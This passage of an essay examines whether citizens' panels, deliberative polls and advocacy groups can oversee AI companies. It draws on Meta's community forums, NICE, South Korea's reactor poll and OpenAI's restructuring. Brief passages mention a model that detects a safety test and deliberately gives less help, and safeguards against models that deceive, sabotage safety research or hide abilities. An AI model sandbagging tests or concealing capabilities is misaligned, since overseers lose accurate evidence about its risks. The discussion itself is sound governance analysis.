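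Meta's public account made the changes sound larger. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) wrote for the company that participants' perspectives had changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions. The only change of that size in the published results was on a factual question about what it means when a chatbot "hallucinates", or produces false information. The share of Germans who answered correctly rose from 39.5% to 60%. The largest change in any country's support for or opposition to a proposal was about 16 percentage points.

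Participants learned less about how the technology works. After the 2023 forum, fewer than half in every country could identify an accurate definition of how chatbots work, although the briefing contained the answer. Among American participants in the 2025 wearables forum, the share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%.

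### What participants wanted from chatbots and agents

In 2023, participants cared most about being informed and having control. After discussion, between 78% and 88% in each country were willing to let a chatbot use their past conversations if it told them and let them see and delete their history. But support for having chatbots say in every reply that they are machines fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain. The share of participants in Spain who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 38% to 54%, one of the largest changes of opinion, while the other three countries remained divided.

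Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In Brazil, 78% of participants wanted developers to limit chatbots to friendly companionship and rule out romance, but 64% agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots however they liked within the law. At least 42% must therefore have supported both. A citizens' assembly would probably have noticed the conflict when it tried to write a recommendation, but Meta could follow whichever answer it preferred after the poll.

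The 2024 forum discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes nineteen proposals and a control group of about 1,000. Participants preferred agents that let users actively choose what to remember and that asked clarifying questions before producing anything. They were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without showing clearly what they were doing.

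In November 2025, Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta for the industry-wide forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants in India and the United States favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to those uses if, for example, the user had to approve the final step. They also liked agents that adapted to local culture, but preferred that agents ask about a user's customs rather than guess. Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary gives percentages, so readers can't tell from them how far discussion changed these views.

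Advocacy groups had a small part in this forum. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, helped vet the briefing, and some of the reviewers also served on the expert panels. The Center's published role ended with the event, and it had no power to check what the six companies did with the answers.

### Who should set the rules for AI glasses

Meta's own forum that November dealt more directly with oversight, because it asked who should decide how people use AI glasses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on 319 American participants.

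| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses should decide for themselves when to record (opposed) | 55% | 73% |
| The user should control processing and recording (in favour) | 73% | 86% |
| Workplaces and schools should set the rules on their premises (in favour) | 63% | 80% |
| There should be no rules for use in public (in favour) | 36% | 24% |

These figures are weaker evidence than those from 2023. The report shows that participants and the control group held similar views beforehand, but not how the control group's views changed.

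For public places, 68% of participants ended up wanting people to decide for themselves, guided by social norms, while 39% wanted governments to decide and 24% wanted companies to. Most participants opposed leaving the decision to companies. This result was awkward for Meta, the sponsor, which deserves some credit for asking. But the survey did not offer an independent regulator, a citizens' panel or an advocacy group as a possible decision-maker, so it can't show whether participants would have preferred one of these to companies or governments.

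### Why participants became more positive about AI

The lab gives figures for ten national samples from 2023 to 2025. In all ten, participants were more positive about AI's effect on their lives after the forum than before. The increase was about 12 percentage points in India, Nigeria and Turkey, but only one point in South Africa. In the United States, the share with a positive view rose from 50% to 54% in 2023 and from 38% to 47% in 2025. American opinion had become less favourable between the two forums, and the 2025 group was less positive after its discussions than the 2023 group had been before them.

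A company that sells AI products has an interest in this effect, but that doesn't mean the forums were biased. The briefings covered drawbacks, and people may simply become less wary of a technology once they understand it or try it. In 2023, the share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in every country by the second survey. However, the published comparison with the control group covers only the proposals, so it doesn't show how much of the new optimism came from the forum. Ruling out a slant in the briefings would require comparing the change in optimism with the control group's, and ideally running a similar forum with a different sponsor.

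### What Meta and the other companies changed

Meta called its community forums "a new method for making decisions" when it announced the virtual-reality forum in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022). Participants in that forum, the largest of them, considered how far the owners of virtual worlds should be responsible for preventing bullying and harassment. Meta names only one product change from the forums in its overview. It says the virtual-reality forum's results "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech, to people who build public worlds on its Horizon platform.

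Even this example leaves some doubt about the forum's influence. Meta does not identify the proposal or survey result that led to the decision, or say whether its staff were already working on the tool. Meta also says it focused the forum on closed virtual spaces, whereas mute assist is for public ones. The discussions may well have persuaded Meta that the problem was serious, but no published record links the participants' recommendations to the tool.

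Meta's statements about AI are broader. In April 2024, Broxmeyer wrote that teams were reviewing the 2023 results because they could "help plan for future work". Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, says the results helped shape "some of the most foundational choices to date" in its AI products. That may be true, but an outsider could check it only by knowing which choices Meta means and what it would have done without the forum. Many companies, for example, would have let users delete their chat history without consulting 1,545 people.

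Democracy Technologies found that Meta had made no agreement about follow-up in 2023, whereas governments that convene citizens' panels often agree in advance to at least consider the recommendations. Some participants were unsure why the company was consulting them. Kris Rose, then Meta's head of governance insights, called it "a fair question" whether the company was committed to using the results.

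Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that Meta later promised to publish more about how it uses the forums. But Meta's summary of the industry-wide forum, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, lists findings without naming any product changes, and Stanford's announcement doesn't name any either. In that announcement, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, says the results underscore the importance of the company's existing "key focus areas", which suggests that Cohere heard nothing that required it to change course.

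Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has organised hundreds of deliberative polls and believes in the method. After press reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines, she complained in *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) that a small group of people still often sets the rules for AI behind closed doors. She concluded that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and called on policymakers to create institutions that encourage companies to use deliberation.

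Siu has also announced a 2026 industry-wide forum with more companies and a wider range of subjects. Meta's overview and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's page for a July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, list no forum later than November 2025 and give no results from the new round. The symposium was invitation-only and covered trust in AI and obstacles to adopting it. Those subjects are useful to a company that wants more customers, but they are not closely related to holding the company to account.

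### What was never on the agenda

In 2023, Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics and questions with the Stanford researchers, and Meta selected the four countries. Outside experts could correct the briefing. Participants could choose what to ask the panel but, as in other deliberative polls, could not add a proposal to the survey.

The public notice for the 2023 forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, mentioned the general dangers of misuse, lost jobs and dependence on chatbots, but the proposals that participants rated were about matters such as privacy, sources, offensive jokes and romance. The 2024 forum dealt with how agents should treat their users, and the highest-stakes uses reported from the industry-wide forum were medical and financial tasks. No published question or proposal from any of the forums covered how much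 risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, when a company should hold back a model, or whether Meta was following its safety framework.

Meta's own criteria would allow such questions. The company says a topic suits a forum if it is important to society, involves difficult trade-offs that people are likely to disagree on, and affects more than one product. How much danger to accept from a new model meets all three conditions. The answer could also prevent Meta from launching a product, whereas the company could follow most of the advice it has received so far by changing a setting or adding a notice.

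## What can ordinary citizens judge about technical risk?

The decision to release a dangerous model depends partly on how much harm people should tolerate and whether the company kept its promises. Ordinary citizens can judge both without a science degree. A company could defend keeping catastrophic risk off a forum's agenda by arguing that ordinary people know too little biology or computer science to judge it, but that defence treats the release as a purely technical decision.

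### A model near a danger level

A hypothetical company has a safety framework that forbids it to release any model that gives beginners serious help with biological weapons, defined as raising the share of beginners who can produce a workable plan by 20 percentage points or more. To test a new model, the company gives 80 biology students a harmless task of similar difficulty. Forty use the model and forty have only the internet. Six students with the model succeed, compared with two without it. The difference is 10 points, half the limit, and the company wants to launch.

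Someone first had to choose the 20-point limit by deciding what harm would be intolerable, and at what probability. An attack that would kill 100,000 people and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year causes 100 deaths a year on average, the same as a hazard that kills 100 people every year. Many people would still find the attack worse, and no biologist can tell them they are wrong. To decide this, a panel would need to know what the model is good for, who would benefit, who would be in danger and what comparable risks society already accepts. Experts would have to describe the possible harms, but the members would not need to know how to run the test.

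They would need far more help to decide whether the test shows that the model is below the limit. With only 40 students in each group, luck has a large effect. The usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 23 points, so the result is compatible with both no help from the model and help above the limit. A panel member can follow that once a statistician has explained it, but a specialist would raise further doubts. The harmless task may have been harder than the real one, the students may not have known how to use the model well, or the model may have detected the test and given less help than it could. To weigh these doubts, the panel would need to hear from specialists who had seen the raw results and disagreed about them. Even then, members would largely be deciding which specialist to believe.

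Part of this dispute is still about values. The company points to its best estimate, which is half the limit, while a critic replies that nobody has ruled out a breach. The two may agree on every number and differ only on how sure the company should be before it launches. Courts also have to decide how much certainty to require, and they demand more in a criminal trial than in a civil one. A lay panel could set the standard of proof for AI before anyone knows the test result. If the panel required the whole interval to lie below 20 points, this model would fail. With 200 students in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 4 to 16 points, and the model would pass.

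A panel can more easily establish whether the company followed its own procedure. Suppose the framework promised a test with at least 100 participants and an outside reviewer's signature before launch, but the company used 80 participants and the reviewer signed two days after launch. A panel could discover both facts from dated records if it had the right to demand them and to question staff. It would need an investigator and a lawyer more than a biologist. But if the framework promised only something vague, such as "adequate" safeguards, the panel would need a specialist to explain what would have been adequate before it could say whether the company broke its promise.

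### What a trial jury has that a panel lacks

Trial juries already decide technical disputes, such as whether a drug caused an injury, after hearing experts contradict each other. Jurors, like panel members, are lay people chosen by lottery who must reach a conclusion without becoming experts.

But a court gives jurors a lot of help. Each side has a lawyer who has read the other side's expert report and knows which points to challenge. Witnesses who lie risk prosecution. Each party can force the other to hand over documents, and a judge keeps out the weakest evidence and explains the standard of proof. If the jury makes a serious mistake, the loser can appeal. A citizens' panel has none of this unless its sponsor or the law provides it. Its members usually question the experts themselves, and they can't ask for a missing test result if they don't know it is missing.

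A jury also hears from two parties who each want to expose the other's mistakes. When a company presents its own safety test to a panel, there may be nobody in the room with that motive. An opposing expert would need the raw data and several weeks to study them before she could cross-examine the company.

Jurors mostly decide what happened. A citizens' panel does the same when it checks whether a company ran a promised test, but to judge whether a model is safe to release, it has to forecast what people will do with it.

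### Can a group know more than its members?

There is a mathematical argument for trusting a large panel on matters of fact. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published it in 1785, and it now goes by the name of the jury theorem. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, such as whether the model is below its danger level. A panel has *n* members, where *n* is an odd number, and each member independently has a probability *p* of being right. The chance that the majority is right is

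P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum covers every *k* greater than *n*/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*.

| Members | Majority right if each member is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each member is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A large panel deciding by majority vote can be very reliable even if each member is right only slightly more than half the time, because members make different mistakes, which mostly cancel out. If each member is right slightly less than half the time, adding members makes the panel less reliable. That could easily happen with a technical question whose obvious answer is wrong.

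The argument also depends on members being independent, which a panel's members are not. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that courtroom jurors and members of many expert panels all vote on the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the briefing on a model is fair 80% of the time and misleading 20% of the time. Each member has a 70% chance of being right after a fair briefing and a 20% chance after a misleading one. Each member is then right 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2), just as in the table. But a panel of 101 will almost always be right after a fair briefing and almost always wrong after a misleading one, so its majority is right about 80% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if members' errors were independent. Adding another thousand members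 would not help, because they would all read the same briefing.

Leaving out the briefing wouldn't solve this, since uninformed members would do no better than guess. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (2016) describes a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. An organiser can partly remedy this by convening several panels, each briefed by different people. With the figures above, three panels of 33 would each be right about 80% of the time, and at least two of the three would be right about 89% of the time. But this works only if errors in the briefings are independent. If all three rely on the company's own test of 80 students, a flaw in that test will mislead all three panels.

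### Diversity and the missing oracle

Landemore's case for lay groups relies on discussion, so it does not need the members to be independent. *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (Landemore, 2013) builds on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best individual ones. The best individuals tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same place.

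She gives the example of three members of the French parliament choosing a city for a pilot programme. One suggests Marseille, which would score 7 out of 10 if anyone could measure it. Another says Paris would be better (8). The third objects that Paris is expensive and proposes Grenoble (9), which prompts the first to think of Caen (10). All three already knew about Caen, but none had thought of it first. Three people who thought alike might have stopped at Marseille.

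Hong and Page's theorem requires a hard problem, reasonably capable members who get stuck in different places, and a large pool to draw them from. It also assumes an "oracle", Landemore's term for some way for the group to tell accurately and with little effort how good each suggestion is. In her example, everyone sees that Grenoble is better than Paris as soon as someone says so. Benson objects in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* that this assumption leads her to underestimate the complexity of political problems. Landemore herself calls the argument "purely a priori" and says that applying it to real democracies would take more work.

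The test of the AI model shows why Benson's objection matters. One specialist says the students used the model badly, and another says they used it as well as any beginner would. No panel member can tell which is right, and the panel may need to run another test to find out. The three French politicians also agree on what makes a city suitable, whereas people who disagree about how to weigh medical benefits against the risk of an attack would not all recognise the same answer as the best.

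Diversity is more useful for thinking of things that could go wrong. A nurse or a farmer may describe a route to harm that the company's testers overlooked. The panel members don't need to know whether it is real, because specialists can check.

### Lay values inside a technical system

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, has tried to separate what lay people should judge from what experts should. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council whose members reflected the make-up of the population. They met twice a year and served for three years, with a third leaving each year. NICE's chairman wrote in *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (NICE, 2008) that the institute and its advisers were well qualified to make scientific judgments but had "no special legitimacy"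 to impose their own social values. The Council therefore advised on values, while expert committees appraised the treatments. NICE's board decided how to use the Council's reports.

The 2008 report describes a meeting about the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, the unit NICE uses to compare treatments. One QALY is a year of perfect health, or two years at half that quality of life. A treatment that raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.7 for five years gains her one QALY. In 2008 NICE generally accepted treatments that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and rejected those that cost more than £30,000. It asked the Council whether a gain should count for more if the patient was severely ill.

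At the start, 20 of the 26 Council members present said NICE should consider severity, three said it should not and three did not know. When NICE asked whether to build severity into the formula or leave it to the committees' judgment, only six were ready to choose, and they split evenly. Several had not understood the difference. After a staff member explained it, eleven chose, and they also split almost evenly. By the end of two and a half days, the Council had voted 24 to 2 to consider severity, and all 24 wanted to leave it to the committees' judgment. They reasoned that the formula already partly accounted for severity, and that complicating it would make decisions harder for the public to understand.

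Members also found a problem with the questionnaire that NICE used to score quality of life. When they each filled it in, a woman who used a wheelchair scored below zero, which implied that she would be better off dead. NICE's technical adviser replied that the questionnaire was meant to describe populations, so it would not fit every individual. Another member then noticed that giving disabled people higher scores could work against them, because treatments would appear to do them less good. The Council asked for a thorough review of the questionnaire.

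The members saw that a technical score contained a judgment about whose life is worth living, and that most of the people who made this judgment had not lived the kind of life they were judging, even though no member could have designed a better questionnaire that weekend. A panel could examine an AI danger level in the same way, for instance by asking why the invented company tested only beginners and ignored trained biologists with bad intentions.

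NICE studied severity again in 2025, in a smaller exercise called NICE Listens. The organisers recruited 30 people, 23 of whom finished, and gave them ten hours of workshops over nine weeks. The organisers used Lego bricks to show that money spent on one treatment is not available for another. In its notes on the method, NICE concludes that this kind of dialogue can show broadly whether people find the current cut-offs too high or too low, but is unsuitable for choosing the right figures.

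The same limitation would probably apply to AI. A panel could say that a 20-point limit is too lax, but it would have little basis for preferring 12 points to 14. Experts could instead ask members to make a series of choices between hypothetical models with different benefits and dangers, work out which limit best fits those choices, and ask the panel to approve or reject it.

### South Korea's reactor panel

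In 2017 South Korea asked a much larger panel about nuclear power. President Moon Jae-in had halted construction of two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, which were 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion. After an outcry, he agreed to seek the public's considered view through a deliberative poll.

According to Participedia, an online database of public participation, the organisers surveyed 20,000 people, found 5,981 who were willing to take part, and drew 500 of them by lottery. They balanced the sample by sex, age and initial opinion of the reactors. Including opinion guards against a bias that quotas on sex and age alone would miss. Over 33 days, participants received a 70-page book and eleven video lectures. Supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote a chapter of the book, and half of the copies had the two chapters in reverse order. Nuclear experts checked the figures in these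 chapters but not the other arguments.

The participants then spent three days together, in a format closer to a trial than that of most panels. In each session, both sides presented their case, the participants talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and each group asked each side one question. The side being questioned had two minutes to answer, its opponents had two minutes to rebut, and the first side then had one minute to reply.

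At the end, 59.5% of the 471 participants voted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to abandon them. Jung (2017) reported in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* that the gap was well outside the 3.5-point margin of error and that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their minds. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019) reported in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori* that about 130 participants were undecided before the three-day meeting and about 13 after it. Moon accepted the result and construction resumed.

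In the same survey, 53.2% wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. The two positions are consistent, although the Carnegie Endowment (2017) called the combination "ironic". Someone can think it wasteful to abandon reactors that have already cost $1.4 billion and also not want the country to start any more.

The panel shows that lay people will work hard at a technical subject and can reach a more nuanced view than simply supporting or opposing nuclear power, but not that they can judge whether a reactor is safe. Participants named safety as their main concern, but the organisers asked them to choose a policy, not to assess the engineering, and there was no correct answer to score them against. When Japan held a deliberative poll on nuclear power in 2012, support for abolishing it rose significantly, as Matsui (2020) notes in comparing the two countries. Japan's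 poll came a year after the Fukushima disaster and concerned national goals for 2030, so both groups may have understood the technology equally well and still wanted different things.

Many participants said that an hour was too short for a group of nine or ten, especially when the group spent much of it drafting its single question. Outside critics thought the whole timetable was too fast. Huang, Chen and Park (2021) argue in *Democratic innovations as a party tool* that the government used the poll to promote its energy policy.

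### How much people learn, and from whom

Participants in such exercises do learn facts, though unevenly. When South Korea consulted a citizens' panel about spent nuclear fuel in 2020, the share who correctly answered a question about energy imports rose from 48.2% to 68.5% after months of consultation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"*. In Meta's 2023 forum, most participants could not identify how a chatbot works even after reading the answer. Spotting a weakness in an experiment, as the test of the invented model would require, is harder than knowing such facts.

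What panel members learn depends heavily on the information organisers give them. Roberts (2020), in *Experts and evidence*, cites research in which this information influenced members' opinions more than anything else did. Panels are partly meant to have this effect, but it becomes a problem when members follow an expert because of her title or confidence, or because nobody has offered them another view of the issue.

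The most thorough survey of this problem is Newig's review of 92 studies, *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* He finds that experts do influence what panels recommend, most of all when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or the choice of experts is secretive or one-sided. Panels with plenty of time, competing experts and neutral facilitators consistently reinterpreted what they heard and reached their own conclusions. A quick session on an AI company's weapons test, with confidential evidence and the company's own scientists as witnesses, would combine all the conditions Newig warns about.

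Müller, Kennedy and Maher transcribed more than 380,000 words spoken at the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 and tracked which topics came up after each expert testified (*Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*). The experts influenced the discussions that followed but did not dominate them. Members reacted less strongly to women's testimony than to men's, so something other than the quality of the evidence probably affected whom they listened to.

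Hearing a second group of experts can also undo the effect of the first. In March 2021, researchers in Finland convened 70 people online to discuss pandemic restrictions. Half of them questioned health experts on the first day, and a lawyer and a sociologist on the second. The other half met the same experts in reverse order. Those who began with the health experts moved towards stricter rules on the first day and back on the second, and the order made no clear difference to participants' final views. However, the group was small, and everyone in it had lived with the restrictions for a year. People new to a subject such as biosecurity might depend more on whoever speaks first.

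At Shin-Gori, the last speaker seems to have influenced participants' answers. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) analysed the written answers in the final survey and found that unexpectedly many were about compensating or protecting people who lived near reactors. The briefing materials had barely mentioned the subject, apart from about five seconds in one video. But shortly before the survey, a speaker for the side opposing the reactors had described residents near another plant who had spent years demanding to be moved. Kim and Yim, who are nuclear engineers, attribute the answers to recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest information. Participants may instead have found the residents' case convincing. Either way, nobody had checked the speaker's claims, and there was no time left to challenge them.

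### Secrecy and speed

Some evidence about AI is too dangerous to show to a hundred people. For example, a successful plan from the weapons test would be close to a set of instructions. If only a few cleared members read it, the others would have to trust their account, just as an advocacy group's members would.

Secrecy matters much less for the other two judgments. Members can discuss how many deaths would be intolerable without reading instructions for making a virus. To check whether the company followed its procedure, they need the number of participants, the dates and the reviewer's signature, which the company could release safely. So secrecy mostly limits panels in judging whether the test proves the model safe enough, which is the question they are already least able to answer.

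Panels can also be too slow for some decisions. A company can wait 33 days for a panel before a launch, because it chooses the launch date, but it can't wait that long when someone is already using its model to attack a hospital.

The August essay *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a division of labour that deals with much of this. Assemblies would state society's values and decide how much risk to bear in pursuit of them. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because that work is urgent, requires expert knowledge and may involve dangerous information. An assembly would set limits on emergency action in advance, and officials would act quickly within them. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether the institutions had acted legitimately.

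A panel might decide in January that officials may suspend a model for up to 72 hours on evidence that it is helping an attacker, but may not search users' private conversations and must publish their reasons within a month. If an emergency came in June, officials could act without convening a hundred people overnight. But the panel could set limits only for emergencies that experts had foreseen, and officials would have to improvise in any others.

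Xiyue's division is sensible, but it does not cover the decision to launch a model, because the essay treats technical diagnosis as a response to an incident. A company's tests of a new model are also technical and partly secret, though there is usually time to examine them. Specialists should still examine them, but a panel could set the standard of proof beforehand and later ask the specialists to justify their conclusion in plain language.

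Reviewing an emergency afterwards is harder than the essay suggests, because members would know how it had ended. If officials suspended a model and no attack followed, the suspension might look needless even if it had prevented one. The panel would have to see what officials knew at each stage, and some of that would be secret. Deciding whether an official kept within a 72-hour limit would be easier.

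### AI agents that deliberate for people

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago have proposed a different way around the problems of secrecy and speed in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). Their method gives each person an AI agent that interviews her and then argues for her views in a discussion with other agents. The agents can finish before a human panel could assemble, and in principle they could also read confidential documents that the people they represent will never see.

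The researchers recruited 746 Americans online. Each participant helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways, in random order and on a different topic each time. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent represented the participant in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single model.

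Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire that participants completed after each process. The figure is about 58% when calculated from the effects reported for participants' side-by-side comparison of all three processes, and about 40% when calculated from the ratings they gave during the discussions. Agents did better than the single model on every measure, but how close they came to direct participation depends on the measure.

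These results don't compare agents with a citizens' panel, because even the direct version put one human among four machines. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, participants were evenly split between preferring that and preferring to have an agent. The study measured whether people liked the process, not whether it produced better decisions.

To find out what gives an agent influence, the researchers ran 5,947 further discussions among agents representing invented people. They measured how close the final budget came to what each person had wanted. For example, if someone wanted a 40/30/20/10 split and the group settled on 30/30/20/20, ten points of the budget had moved, so the match was 90%. Agents got closer matches when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Speaking later also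 helped. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on four other models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less.

A person who knew these tricks could gain more than their share of influence, and 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation. Organisers could limit message length and run every agent on the same model, but they would then have to choose the model, which is awkward when the public is meant to oversee the companies that make these models. In the experiment with human participants, the agents ran on Google's Gemini.

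Agents may also agree too readily. In an earlier trial, agents asked to draft a policy reached agreement at the first opportunity every time, so the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. One participant wrote of the budget discussion, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled."

The most doubtful use of agents is judging confidential material, which the study did not test. If an agent reads the results of a weapons test and recommends a launch, the person it represents cannot check whether it understood the evidence or why it conceded. The quality of the judgment would then depend on the model's grasp of biology. The citizen would contribute only her tolerance for risk, which a panel could ask her about without revealing any secrets. The researchers also discarded 53 discussions because the models refused to talk about biological research.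 Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it, and this evidence does not justify going further.

### Specialists who work for advocacy groups

An advocacy group's supporters do not need to understand confidence intervals, because the group can hire someone who does. That person can respond within hours of a new announcement. In the invented case, a statistician could work out from the two success rates and the number of students in each group that the test had not ruled out a breach. She could do so only if the company published those figures rather than just stating that the model was "below the threshold".

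Some advocacy groups can hire specialists more easily than others. AI companies compete for the same people and can usually pay much more, so a small group might afford one biologist and have nobody who understands cyberattacks. This is why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the state to pay for technical consultants.

An advocacy group's specialist also works for an organisation with a cause. A group that campaigns against a company has little reason to publicise a reassuring test result, just as the company has little reason to publicise an alarming one. Supporters who trust the group's specialist are in much the same position as panel members who have heard only one witness, and may be worse off, since a panel's organisers can invite a second witness who disagrees.

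Such partisanship does less harm when the other side can answer. At Shin-Gori, a coalition of campaigners against the reactors presented its case, so participants did not have to find the weaknesses in the industry's arguments by themselves. The organisers of NICE Listens instead interviewed representatives of seven advocacy groups before the workshops. These groups speak for people with conditions such as dementia and sickle cell disease, and they were included partly because some of the most severely ill patients could not take part.

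Hiring experts doesn't give an advocacy group any special authority on how much danger is tolerable. Its biologist can tell a citizens' panel what a biological attack would probably do, but her opinion on whether faster medical research would justify the risk deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

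## What can advocacy groups do as watchdogs, and where do they fail?

Since 2025, advocacy groups have overseen AI companies mostly by comparing each company's published promises with its conduct and reporting any difference to someone with more power, usually a journalist, a state attorney general or a judge. The results have depended largely on whether that person could withhold something the company needed.

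### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, and the charity's board controlled the business that makes ChatGPT. Investors reportedly objected to this arrangement after the board briefly fired CEO Sam Altman in November 2023, and the next year the company began planning to end the charity's control. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, a 2025 account of the dispute, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to block the plan.

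In an open letter of 17 April 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of lawyers, AI experts, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, opposed OpenAI's plan to give control to a for-profit company. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reported that more than 30 people signed, including nine former employees. The signatories based their argument on charity law. OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, benefits humanity. Building such a system is not itself the charitable purpose. The signatories therefore argued that making it easier to finance one did not justify the change in control.

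On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it had made "after hearing from civic leaders" (quoted in Lawfare). Later that month the Not For Private Gain coalition told the attorneys general that the new plan might be a step in the right direction, but that OpenAI had published too little detail for anyone to know.

Two other groups tried to influence public opinion. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, and the Tech Oversight Project released *The OpenAI Files*. The 50-page report describes how OpenAI had changed and draws partly on confidential conversations with former employees. The Midas Project also organised an open letter asking OpenAI to explain its plans, and more than 10,000 people signed it.

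OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, after the two attorneys general had won 20 concessions in return for not objecting. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the most important concession requires the new company's directors to put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security. The coalition called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal but said it was still contrary to the mission.

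The groups probably helped bring this about, though it is hard to say how much. The attorneys general had their own lawyers, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival, was suing to stop the same plan. But months before the two attorneys general settled, the coalition, which included people who had worked at OpenAI, had given them a detailed legal argument that they had the power to act on.

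Campaigners kept checking OpenAI's conduct after it reached an agreement with California. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which appeared a year later, grades the company on each term. One term required another director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline, which left nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also serving on the company's board. The campaigners judged that OpenAI had met the minimum but not the intent, and they had made a similar complaint to California's attorney general in May 2026. They also listed business deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders own stakes, including more than $2 billion held by Altman. Much of that evidence had come out in Musk's lawsuit, and the campaigners had no right to demand it themselves.

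### The Midas Project and California's safety law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Encode, a nonprofit with three staff, had worked on the bill. The Midas Project soon began using the law to check OpenAI.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute over the Midas Project's earlier allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework, this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

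OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but the company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have fixed an unclear rule before the release. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

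OpenAI may have been right about the model, but a company deserves some suspicion when it interprets its own rule on the day the rule would restrict it. Outsiders could not determine whether OpenAI was right, because that depended on test results and expert opinions inside the company.

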